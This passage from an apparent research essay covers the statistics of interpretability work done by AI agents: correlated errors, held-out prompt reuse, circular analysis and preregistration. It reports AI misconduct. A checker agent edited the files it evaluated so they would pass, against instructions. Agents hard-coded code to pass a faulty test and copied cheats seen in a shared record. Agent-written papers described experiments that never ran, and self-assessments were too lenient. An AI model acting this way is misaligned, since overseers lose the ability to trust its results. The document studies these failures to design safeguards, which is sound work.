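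All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, so agreement was some evidence, but unanimous verdicts from nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be debatable, because people also disagree about many of these sentences.

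Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when their companies and architectures differed. One possible explanation for the similarity between accurate models is that they are marked wrong mostly on questions with a wrong answer key, where they would all give the same correct answer.

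These results are about answering fixed questions. Agents that run experiments could share fewer errors, because a new experiment brings in evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own language model. They could also share more errors if they all work on the same activations with the same tools.

### Systems that check their own claims

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system has two loops. The discovery loop starts with a request such as "find features for Spanish". It groups prompts with similar activations and looks for features that separate the groups, using Benjamini and Hochberg's correction. A language model then rejects most of the features that pass, and 0.2% to 4% of the initial candidates remain.

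In the explanation loop, an agent tests one or more explanations of a feature on its own prompts and scores each on seven metrics. It then revises the explanation where the scores are weakest and tests again. For one feature, the first explanation was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. Using the loop, the agent found that the feature responds to informal French phrasing, which the first explanation did not mention.

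The loop is a real test, because the activations can show that the agent's explanation is wrong. But the agent chooses which prompts to try, and four of the seven metrics depend on a language model's judgement. In the headline comparison, a refined explanation ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are weaker evidence than they look, because up to four refined explanations competed against one original. With four, a refined one would come first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The French example is better evidence that refinement helps.

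*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, in which the agent that verifies results is separate from the one that runs experiments. Two other agents propose hypotheses and decide on revisions. The verification agent first checks that the reported numbers come from completed experiments. If the results support a conclusion, it then tests whether the conclusion holds with other methods, datasets or models.

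In one case study, the system found an attention head in Pythia-1B that matters for reporting what somebody else believes. Removing it cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34% but barely affected the prediction of ordinary text. The system also found similar heads in Pythia-2.8B and in OLMo, a separate family of models. A chance pattern in one set of prompts would be unlikely to recur in other models.

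The agents' agreement is less independent than their separate roles suggest, for two reasons. First, all four agents in the case studies ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the verifier probably shares many of the experimenter's blind spots. GPT-5.4, from a different company, provides a separate review. Second, the system revises and retests a claim until it passes or the budget runs out. If a false claim had a 20% chance of passing each independent attempt, it would pass at least once in five attempts 67% of the time.

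Wang and colleagues also had three human experts and two language models grade how well Mechanist and two other systems reproduced 16 published claims. Both groups ranked Mechanist first, but the experts scored the systems further apart. The researchers take this as a sign that experts notice subtle methodological errors that the models miss.

Agents can also agree because they are optimizing for the same score. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that explains features in Gemma-2-2B and gave it tools for testing hypotheses and steering the model. They compared it with Delphi, a standard tool that writes an explanation from examples in one pass. The score measures how well a language model can use an explanation to predict where the feature is active. Over 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6% and Delphi 83.8%, and their scores correlated at 0.81.

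Some of that correlation must arise because certain features are easier to explain than others. But the agent also drifted towards Delphi's style as the researchers adjusted its instructions, because the scorer rewarded that style. On one feature, the agent reworded its explanation 45 times trying to gain two points, without running another experiment.

Human experts averaged only 67.6%, although they had tried to cover exceptions and weak activations. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and this explanation scored 59% at predicting which sentences activate the feature. Delphi's explanation, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5%. If two agents had both chosen Delphi's explanation, their agreement would have reflected the scorer's tendency to give simple rules higher scores as much as anything about the feature.

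### Agents that may already know the answer

A common way to evaluate an interpretability agent is to see whether it reaches the same conclusions as a published study. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tried this with six circuits from the literature. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 investigated each circuit's components, and GPT-5 judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. The agent's results looked competitive with the human analyses.

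The researchers then asked Claude to describe the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small without running any experiments. Claude listed individual attention heads and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit, so it may have relied on the same source as the agent it was judging. For another task, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one, though it did not appear to recall the study.

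In its ordinary work, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still got some attention heads wrong. A reader could easily have taken its reports for independent rediscoveries.

To see how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell substantially. The fall shows that the agent was using its experimental results, since scrambling them would not have affected an agent that relied only on memory. Accuracy may have held steady before that point because the agent filled gaps from memory, or because the results were still readable through the noise.

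The published answer can also be wrong. Earlier work had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored better, even though its answer would have been less informative.

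The paper proposes testing explanations against the model instead. If an agent claims that two heads do the same job, researchers can swap their weights and measure how much the output changes. Human groupings of heads scored higher on this test than the agent's average in all five circuits, and the agent's groupings scored higher than random ones. The test doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it checks only whether heads belong together, not whether the description of their job is right.

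### Checkers that run the code

The best evidence for agent checkers comes from *The Story is Not the Science* by Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026). Their system, MechEvalAgent, evaluates interpretability research by reading the report, running the code and testing the findings on new data and models. They applied it to 30 pieces of work. Agents had produced 20 of these, including 10 attempts to replicate published research. The other 10 were code repositories by human researchers.

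MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found, and another 51 they had missed. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well a circuit worked. MechEvalAgent got 0.72, and the values differed because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. In another project, the report used the phrase "strongly supports" to describe the results for a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

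The experts also found 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, a report presented an effect of 0.13 as an average over a whole task, when it came from a single part. The code still runs with an error like this, so someone can find it only by checking what the number measures.

The checker's agreement with the experts fell sharply, to about 45%, when it could read only the report or could read the code but not run it. These weaker versions reported too many failures.

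The 80% figure has limits. The three experts also co-wrote the study, and only one of them examined each project. Some of the 51 extra failures depend on how one reads the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this, and the researchers had to restrict its file access.

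A much larger experiment suggests the same conclusion. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates to 19 November, followed 936 agents for twelve weeks. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 35 human laboratories ran the agents, which wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Most of the experiments trained or probed small open language models.

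The agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text. The referees were tested on 16 drafts with a known flaw and on corrected versions that openly disclosed the weakness. Maier reports that they caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. An objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely when the draft was flawed, which makes it almost no evidence of a flaw. The referees could not tell drafts that disclosed the weakness from drafts that concealed it.

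A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of 120 minor ones. A text-only referee is therefore a reasonable source of things to test, but only running the tests showed which criticisms were decisive. Maier also reports that many agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models, with about two-thirds using Claude.

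Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. Maier's account gives two reasons for caution. The scores came from two Gemini models that read only the text, and in the same project 21 text-only judging set-ups had all failed a simple check with scrambled words. The overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured replication procedure.

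Agents are especially poor at checking themselves. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a review of 135 papers written by nine agents. Reviewers found defects in 114 of them, including experiments that never took place and figures that differed from the logs. They also compared 64 of the agents' self-assessments with the work and judged 58 too lenient. The agents varied a lot, though, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity review in 11 of 15 attempts.

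Rerunning code would catch many of these defects, but it would not correct for multiple comparisons. In the earlier example of a hundred agents searching one layer, all 800 false claims came from correct code and valid tests, so rerunning the code would reproduce them all.

### Errors that spread through a shared memory

Agents whose errors start out independent can lose that independence by reading each other's work. Mechanist keeps a global memory of established findings, open questions and unexplored directions, and it adds validated discoveries to the database it draws new hypotheses from. This avoids repeated work. But if a false finding enters the memory as established, later agents may build on it, and their results will then seem to support each other. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, too, the discovery agent passes its evidence to the agent that explains the feature.

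Seeing results can also narrow the search. Maier describes controlled trials from the society of 936 agents in which agents that could see the others' scores explored less and gathered around whichever approach took an early lead. In a search of a model's internals, the early leader's effect is often overestimated because of the winner's curse.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that bad methods can spread in the same way. Across 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code just to pass that test.

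In teams, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing it. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions had no acceptance labels, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

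The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Honest warnings also reduced cheating in teams with one cheater, where 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

These were programming problems with a deliberate flaw, so the percentages probably don't apply to interpretability. Agents studying circuits are also more likely to copy a questionable choice than an obvious cheat. Lenient scoring is a choice they might well copy, because it breaks no rule and raised one circuit's accuracy from about 12% to 97% in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study. If one agent's leniently scored circuit enters a shared record as a success, others may adopt the same scoring, and the record will fill with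 circuits that all appear to work.

Starting a new agent removes part of the influence of an earlier cheat. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39%.

### When to use agents as checkers

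The main argument for agent checkers is that people can't keep up. Bai and colleagues found that a human expert needed 2.2 hours on average to evaluate one project with the full checklist. At that rate, checking the 832 claims from the hundred-agent example would take about 1,830 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. MechEvalAgent usually evaluated an agent's project in less than half an hour, and many copies can run at once. Human reviewers under time pressure often don't run the code at all, so without an agent checker, a claim may not be checked.

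Correlated errors matter less when a check is mechanical than when it requires judgment. If a script recomputes a number from the saved output and gets a different one, it doesn't matter that the checker and the original agent run on the same model. Shared blind spots do matter when the checker has to decide whether a control was suitable or what a result means. Maier reports that agents in the society of 936 were weak at this kind of judgment. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated the lack of significance as proof that there was no effect.

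Some designs try to keep the checker's judgement separate. MechEvalAgent withholds the original report from the agent that repeats the experiments, so that the agent can't copy the conclusion. Torres describes MoltJournal, an experimental journal for agents, which draws its reviewers from different model families where possible. Using different families should help, but Kohli's nine models came from seven families and still provided only about as much evidence as two independent models would. Torres also summarises an account of a protein-design contest in which a separate reviewer agent helped but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions.

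To measure how many independent checkers a group is equivalent to, researchers can give the group claims already known to be true or false, including false ones from networks with random weights, and record which checkers get which claims wrong. The correlation between those errors gives the effective number of checkers for that kind of claim. If five checkers are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, the money for the other four would be better spent on new prompts.

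## Testing on prompts the search has not seen

Testing on new prompts can remove most of the false claims that a search produces by chance. The hundred agents in the earlier example reported 32 true claims and 800 false ones. Suppose someone tests all 832 again on an equal number of new prompts, at the 0.05 level and with 80% power. About 26 true claims and 40 false ones would pass, so the share that are false would fall from 96% to 61%. With four times as many prompts and a threshold of 0.001, about 32 true claims and one false one would pass. These figures hold only if the new prompts had no influence on the search and don't share whatever produced the false claims.

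### Selecting and testing on the same data

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, described the opposite practice, circular analysis or "double dipping", in which a researcher uses the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it. As with the winner's curse, the selected components owe part of their apparent effect to noise, which the researcher then counts as evidence. This distorts the estimates and invalidates the tests, unless the quantity tested is inherently independent of the selection.

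The distortion can also affect comparisons that played no part in the selection. In a simulation published by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a researcher picks the brain region where activity in condition A most clearly exceeds activity in condition D, then compares A with a third condition, B, in that region. The true difference between A and B is zero, but the comparison is significant at p < 0.01 because the selection favoured places where noise had raised A. The false difference disappears when the researcher picks the region using independent data. An agent would make the same mistake if it picked attention heads that respond more to moral prompts than to neutral ones, then reused those moral prompts to report that the heads also respond more to moral prompts than to prompts about manners.

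Begley reports in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer* that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found double dipping in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in one year.

### Ten heads in each of 14 models

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, show how new prompts can affect an interpretability claim. They asked whether models have separate components for moral judgement. A model that completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" may use the same components to judge a rude remark or a risky shortcut.

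The study used 73 pairs of moral phrases, each with a better and a worse version, and 14 open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on the worse version while copying in one attention head's output from the better version, and measured how much the model's verdict changed. They did the same with 32 control pairs on neutral topics such as the weather in Paris. In each model, they kept the ten heads whose effect on the moral pairs most exceeded their effect on the controls.

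The first test marked far too many heads as moral. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs, even after a correction for the number of heads. Because nearly every head moved the verdict more on moral pairs, Liga and colleagues switched to shares, dividing each head's effect on a pair by the total for all heads. In 13 of the 14 models, the ten heads' share was still 1.3 to 2.1 times as large on moral pairs as on controls, and a researcher could have stopped there and reported moral heads.

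The tests used new pairs of prompts that had played no part in choosing the heads. Some pairs contrasted moral conduct (comforting or mocking a crying child). Others contrasted conduct by another standard, such as manners or prudence (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), and a third group described things without judging anyone. The first two groups used the same sentence templates and ended in the same words. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 passed a rule set before the rating. The main tests followed a plan written before any model was run on the new pairs.

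The table gives the heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on the other normative pairs, pooled over the 14 models. A ratio of 1 means the heads do not favour moral content.

| Prompt | Ratio | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two example sentences, then a phrase ending in "is morally" | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.07 (97.5%) |
| Two example sentences, then a phrase ending in "is" | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 (97.5%) |
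| Only the phrase, ending in "is morally" | 1.12 | 1.05 to 1.18 (95%) |

All three intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, a range in which, under the plan, the difference is too small to call the heads moral. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average in the first kind of prompt, the models lost a median of 23% of their preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on the other normative pairs. With ten random heads, the loss was about 1%. The heads do matter, but they seem to serve evaluation in general, so calling them "moral heads" would have been a false discovery.

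### How much the selection had exaggerated

The fall from 1.3–2.1 to about 1 cannot be attributed entirely to circular analysis, because the comparison also changed. The original controls had different endings, different answer words and no conduct to judge. The study's results for sparse autoencoder features isolate the effect of selection better. On the original pairs, two measures of how specific the top features were to moral content were 17.85 and 19.56. Accounting for the selection reduced them to 1.92 and 1.49, so selection had inflated them about ninefold and thirteenfold.

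A later experiment on the new pairs also exaggerated an effect, but by less. The researchers searched for features that separate moral from other normative pairs, then removed them to see whether the moral verdict weakened. Choosing the features on one half of the pairs and removing them on the other half gave an effect about half as large as choosing and removing them on the same pairs. In one small Llama model, the effect fell from about 0.10 to 0.054 on the scale of the verdict. The smaller effect was still clearly above zero, and removing the features barely affected the other normative pairs.

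Testing on held-out pairs was not enough to settle whether any heads favour moral norms. The researchers used half of the new pairs to choose the ten heads whose moral share most exceeded their share on other norms. On the other half, the ratio in favour of moral norms was 1.1 to 1.7, depending on the model and the prompt. But when they instead chose heads that favour non-moral norms, the ratio in favour of those norms on the held-out half was 1.0 to 1.6. When they split the four non-moral norms into two groups of two and chose heads that favour one group, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. A model uses its heads somewhat differently for any two sets of phrases, and these differences recur on new pairs because they are real. Holding out prompts removes only the advantage that selection gets from noise, so the reverse selection is needed to show how large a real difference must be before it counts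 as evidence of a moral preference.

### New words, new templates or new tasks

The same study shows why it matters which prompts a researcher holds out. All the original moral prompts ended in "is morally", while 81 of the 105 neutral prompts used in the feature search ended in "is typically" or "are typically". In one autoencoder, 91 features separated the two groups, but they were mostly detecting the word "morally". Their average activation on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers changed the last word to "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when they changed the last word to "morally".

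A random split of those prompts into discovery and held-out sets would have confirmed all 91 as moral features, because both sets would have had the same endings. Researchers therefore need to hold out whatever their claim is supposed to generalise over:

- **Prompts.** New words in old templates test whether the pattern was an accident of particular sentences.
- **Templates.** New sentence structures and endings test whether the component responds to wording.
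- **Tasks.** A different way of asking tests whether the component does the job in general. Liga and colleagues also had the models choose between two phrases labelled A and B, with no evaluative words. Removing the ten heads hurt the choice on moral pairs more than removing any of 20 random sets in only 6 of the 14 models, so the claim holds only partly for this task.
- **Training runs.** Here the researcher has to hold out whole models and repeat the search in each. Even fine-tuning can reorder the heads. The top head of the original model was among the top ten of its instruction-tuned version in only four of seven cases, although the overall pattern across heads changed little.

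Templates also limit how much evidence a set of prompts contains. Two prompts from the same template usually give more similar results than prompts from different templates. If results within a template have a correlation of $r$, and each template supplies $k$ of the $n$ prompts, the set is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent prompts. This is the formula for agents with correlated errors, applied to groups of prompts. With 500 prompts from 10 templates, $k$ is 50. If $r = 0.2$, the denominator is 10.8 and the effective sample size is about 46.

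| Prompts | Templates | Prompts per template | Effective sample size at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 50 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 278 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 500 |

Writing 4,500 more prompts from the same ten templates adds almost no information, while spreading the original 500 over a hundred templates makes them six times as informative. An agent that treats the original 500 prompts as independent will underestimate its standard error by a factor of 3.3. If the average effect over all possible templates is zero, its test at the 0.05 level will give a false positive about 55% of the time.

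A random split doesn't help here either. Suppose the agent puts 250 prompts in each half, with all ten templates in both, and again treats the prompts as independent. If effects are normally distributed, a false claim that passes on the first half passes again on the second about 70% of the time. The agent should hold out whole templates and analyse one average per template instead of one result per prompt.

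Treating related measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. Liga and colleagues avoided one form of it by resampling the same pairs for all 14 models, so the models did not count as 14 separate samples of phrases. But they treated each pair as independent, although the moral and normative pairs use only four sentence templates. Both groups use the templates in similar proportions, so template effects should largely cancel in the ratio. However, the intervals don't measure how much the ratio would vary with other templates.

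### How the benchmark MIB splits its data

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits and other internal mechanisms. Each of its four tasks has a training set for finding the mechanism, a validation set for tuning the method, a public test set and a private one. Researchers can use the public test set as often as they like while developing a method. Only the organisers have the private test set, and they use it to score the circuits or features that researchers submit.

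The private set for the name-completion task uses names and objects that appear in none of the public data, so a circuit that depended on particular names should lose accuracy. New names alone cannot reveal dependence on the sentence structure, which is why the arithmetic task puts every pair of numbers into six templates. Mueller and colleagues also included two tasks that interpretability researchers had hardly studied, because methods may improve only on the tasks that researchers keep reusing.

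MIB scores methods, so a good result doesn't show that any particular claim an agent makes with the method is true. Keeping some data in a private set would also suit tests of individual claims, but researchers learn something about that set from every score the organisers send back.

### How a held-out set wears out

A set of prompts counts as held out only while the claims tested on it are independent of it. Once an agent has seen one result, its next claim can depend on that result. Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 prompts whose labels come from coin flips, so every rule for predicting the labels has a true accuracy of 50%. An agent proposes random rules and asks for the accuracy of each. By chance, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The agent reverses the rules that scored below 50%, then combines all the rules by majority vote. The combined rule will tend to score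 above 50% on these prompts, even though its true accuracy is still 50%.

| Questions asked | Accuracy of the best single rule | Accuracy of the combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 53% | 55% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% |

If the agent had fixed 400 rules in advance, a Bonferroni correction for 400 tests would account for picking the best one. It doesn't account for the vote, because the agent used the answers to build it. An agent can use the answers this way without intending to cheat, by keeping each change to an analysis that raises the held-out score and combining those changes.

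Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an ordinary case of reusing held-out data. Their analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, none related to the label. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, but could only be 50% on fresh data. Although the analyst had carefully checked each variable against the held-out set, using that set again to test the classifier inflated its measured accuracy.

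When agents share a memory, the result of one agent's test on the held-out prompts can shape what all the others test. A hundred agents that run four tests each can then overfit to those prompts as fast as one agent that runs 400.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the held-out set and reveals as little as possible. A question must give each prompt a value between 0 and 1, for example whether removing a feature changes the model's answer, and the analyst wants the average. The algorithm works as follows:

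1. Whoever holds the set chooses a threshold (0.04 in the experiments), a noise level and a budget of corrections.
2. For each question, the algorithm computes the average on the discovery prompts and on the held-out prompts.
3. It checks whether the two averages differ by more than the threshold, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If they don't, it returns the discovery average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
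5. If they do, it returns the held-out average with noise added, takes one correction off the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget is empty, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here the noise prevents an analyst from learning and exploiting the quirks of individual held-out prompts. In the simulation with 10,000 useless variables, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. When 20 of the variables carried information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

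When the same prompts are reused without added noise, the error in the coin-flip example depends on the number of questions divided by the number of prompts. The number of prompts needed for a fixed accuracy therefore grows in proportion to the number of questions. With the method in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which adds noise to every answer, it grows only with the square root of the number of questions. This is close to the best that any computationally efficient method can do for arbitrary questions of this kind.

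| Method | Adaptive questions that n held-out prompts can answer |
|---|---|
| Plain reuse | In proportion to n |
| Noise added to every answer | In proportion to n², roughly |
| Thresholdout | Exponentially many in n, if slightly fewer than n² need a correction |

These growth rates leave out constants, which are large. The theorem for Thresholdout requires about 1.7 million held-out prompts for each correction in the budget to answer 1,000 questions with an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used far less noise in their simulation than the proof requires, and Thresholdout still worked, but without the guarantee.

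The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for the public rankings of machine learning competitions, reveals even less. It compares each submission with the best score so far and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of one percentage point, the published score can change at most 100 times, however many submissions arrive. This suits a contest with a single score to beat, but it would be of little use to agents with separate claims about different components, because most of the agents would get no answer.

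*The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a holdout set that scientists use only to confirm a hypothesis before publication, after exploring a separate dataset by any method they like. It works for a wider range of hypotheses than Thresholdout, which would help when a claim about a circuit can't be reduced to an average over prompts.

### Why Kaggle's test sets held up

Reusing a test set has often done less harm in practice than the theory allows. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants repeatedly submit predictions that are scored on one test set for a public ranking. A second test set, used once, decides the final result. The researchers compared scores on the two sets to see how far participants had adapted to the first, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

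This is good evidence that ordinary reuse doesn't behave like the coin-flip example, where there was no real pattern to find, so everything the agent learned from the answers was noise. Kaggle participants usually had real patterns to find, and improvements on the public set mostly carried over.

There are several reasons to expect worse results from agents searching a model's internals than from Kaggle participants. Most of the 32,768 features in an autoencoder probably have nothing to do with a given label, so a search is closer to the coin-flip case. Kaggle limits how often participants can submit, while agents can query a held-out set thousands of times an hour unless someone stops them. Held-out sets in interpretability can also be small. Liga and colleagues had 80 moral pairs, which makes each result noisy. Kaggle participants also know they will be ranked on a set they cannot query,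 so they have a reason not to chase small gains on the public one.

Researchers who run many agents could copy Kaggle's design, with one held-out set that the agents may query and a second that the researchers use once, at the end. The drop in effect sizes from the first set to the second would measure how much the agents had adapted to the first.

### Cheap prompts from a single source

Unlike most scientists, interpretability researchers can also write new prompts for each question and never reuse any. By a standard bound, 530 fresh prompts per question are enough for the guarantee described above (1,000 questions, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence). That is 530,000 prompts in total, fewer than Thresholdout's theorem requires for a single correction. Thresholdout needs fewer prompts only when there are more than about 3,000 questions per correction. Running half a million short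 prompts through a small model takes little compute.

Checking the prompts takes more work than generating them. Liga and colleagues needed five people to rate 242 pairs, and they rejected 15 pairs in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. Three language models checked some later pairs. The models passed a test comparing them with the human annotators but were more lenient, so they may have kept some pairs that people would have dropped.

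A bigger problem arises when one generator, whether a person, a script or a language model, writes both the discovery prompts and the new ones, because its habits appear in both. The formula for the effective sample size applies here too, with the generator as the group. If prompts from one generator have a correlation of only 0.05, then 100,000 of them provide about as much information as 20 independent prompts for a claim about language in general. A researcher with a single generator cannot estimate this correlation, because that requires comparing prompts from different generators.

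Using text written by someone else is a partial solution. Liga and colleagues took 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgements. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by a median of 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. This strongly supports the claim that the models need these heads for judgements expressed in evaluative words. It can't show whether the heads are specific to morality, because every scenario was moral.

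### Who should hold the sealed set

The agents that search should not be able to read the sealed prompts, their templates or their stored activations. Telling them not to look is weak protection, because MechEvalAgent edited files against its instructions and many of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated on tests. MIB's arrangement is safer because the private data never reach the researcher's machine. Whoever holds the sealed prompts should also have no stake in the claims, and should preferably get those prompts from a different source than the searchers' prompts.

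The holder can reveal less by answering only yes or no. Dwork and colleagues give a rule for this case based on the number of possible histories of answers. If the holder answers up to 100 questions and stops after three confirmations, there are at most 166,751 histories. The chance that the hundredth question falsely confirms a claim is then at most 166,751 times what it would be on a fresh set. To keep that chance below 5%, the test needs a threshold of about 0.0000003. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 level would need about four and a half times as many prompts to keep the same power at this threshold.

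The holder must keep one count of questions across all the agents and replace the prompt set when that count reaches the limit. A holder with a good supply of templates doesn't need a fixed set, because an agent can submit its claim and the exact test before the holder draws the prompts.

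## Predictions registered before the experiment

Sealed prompts protect a test only if the agent can't change its claim after seeing the result. Suppose an agent predicts that a feature tracks sentiment. On the sealed prompts it finds no link with sentiment, but it notices that the feature is active on reviews that mention actors. It can then write its report as if it had predicted the link with actors. Psychologists call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, point out that a dataset with many variables almost always contains something of interest, so a HARKed report presents the best result of a search as a single planned test. Taking a hypothesis from the data is fine if someone then tests it on other data. Preregistration lets readers see whether a hypothesis was stated before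 the test or taken from its results.

### What a registered prediction has to fix

A vague prediction about the sentiment feature in Pythia-70M might read:

> Feature 26371 plays a role in how Pythia-70M represents sentiment.

Almost any result would fit. The agent could count an association or an intervention, at any token, with a rise or a fall in the output, and nearly all of the 972 analyses listed earlier would still be open to it. An adequate version of the same prediction closes those options:

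| Item | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Component | Feature 26371 of Enkhbayar's autoencoder, layer 3 of Pythia-70M, in the exact published files |
| Intervention | Subtract the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every token |
| Prompts | 400 new film reviews on which the feature is active, four from each of 100 templates the agent has not seen, all ending in "This movie is" |
| Measure | The gap in score between "great" and "terrible" as the next word, positive when it favours the word that matches the review |
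| Direction and minimum size | Removing the feature shrinks the average gap by at least 10 percentage points more than removing a control feature (the average of 20 whose removal changes the activations equally) |
| Exclusions | Reviews on which the intact model favours the wrong word, replaced before anyone removes a feature |
| Stopping rule | One run on all 400 reviews, with no look at partial results |
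| Verdict | A 95% confidence interval from the 100 template averages: supported if all of it is above 10 points, refuted if all of it is below, otherwise undecided |

The 10 points are a judgement, and another researcher might choose 5 or 20. Registration only stops the agent from choosing after it has seen the results. The verdict row matters most, because without it an agent could present an interval from 2 to 14 points as support. The stopping rule is easy to forget, but an agent that tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result has a false-positive rate of about 14% instead of 5%.

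Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for behavioural experiments on language models in which researchers report both their plan and its history, including how many prompt wordings they tried and on which models. Trying fifteen wordings before registering one is not necessarily wrong, but the researcher may have chosen that wording because it gave the expected result. Vaccaro also allows plans in stages if the researcher writes the rule for each next step beforehand. For example, a researcher might plan to add 500 tokens of context to the prompts if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%.

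### Holding an agent to its plan

The simplest record is a dated commit, an entry in the history kept by a version-control tool such as Git. But whoever makes a commit also sets its date and can later rewrite the history, so the commit proves little until a copy is on a server the agent can't alter. Another option is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes completely if a single character of the file changes. A team can publish the hash, keep the plan private, and later show that the plan matches it.

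The holder of the sealed prompts can provide a stronger safeguard by releasing them only after the agent has filed its plan, or by running the agent's registered script without releasing them at all. Because the agent has no access to the prompts before it files its plan, readers don't have to trust the date on the plan.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies preregistration to research that uses a language model to label data. In such research, people can adjust the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want. Under the paper's protocol, researchers register the whole procedure with a list of eligible model families, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

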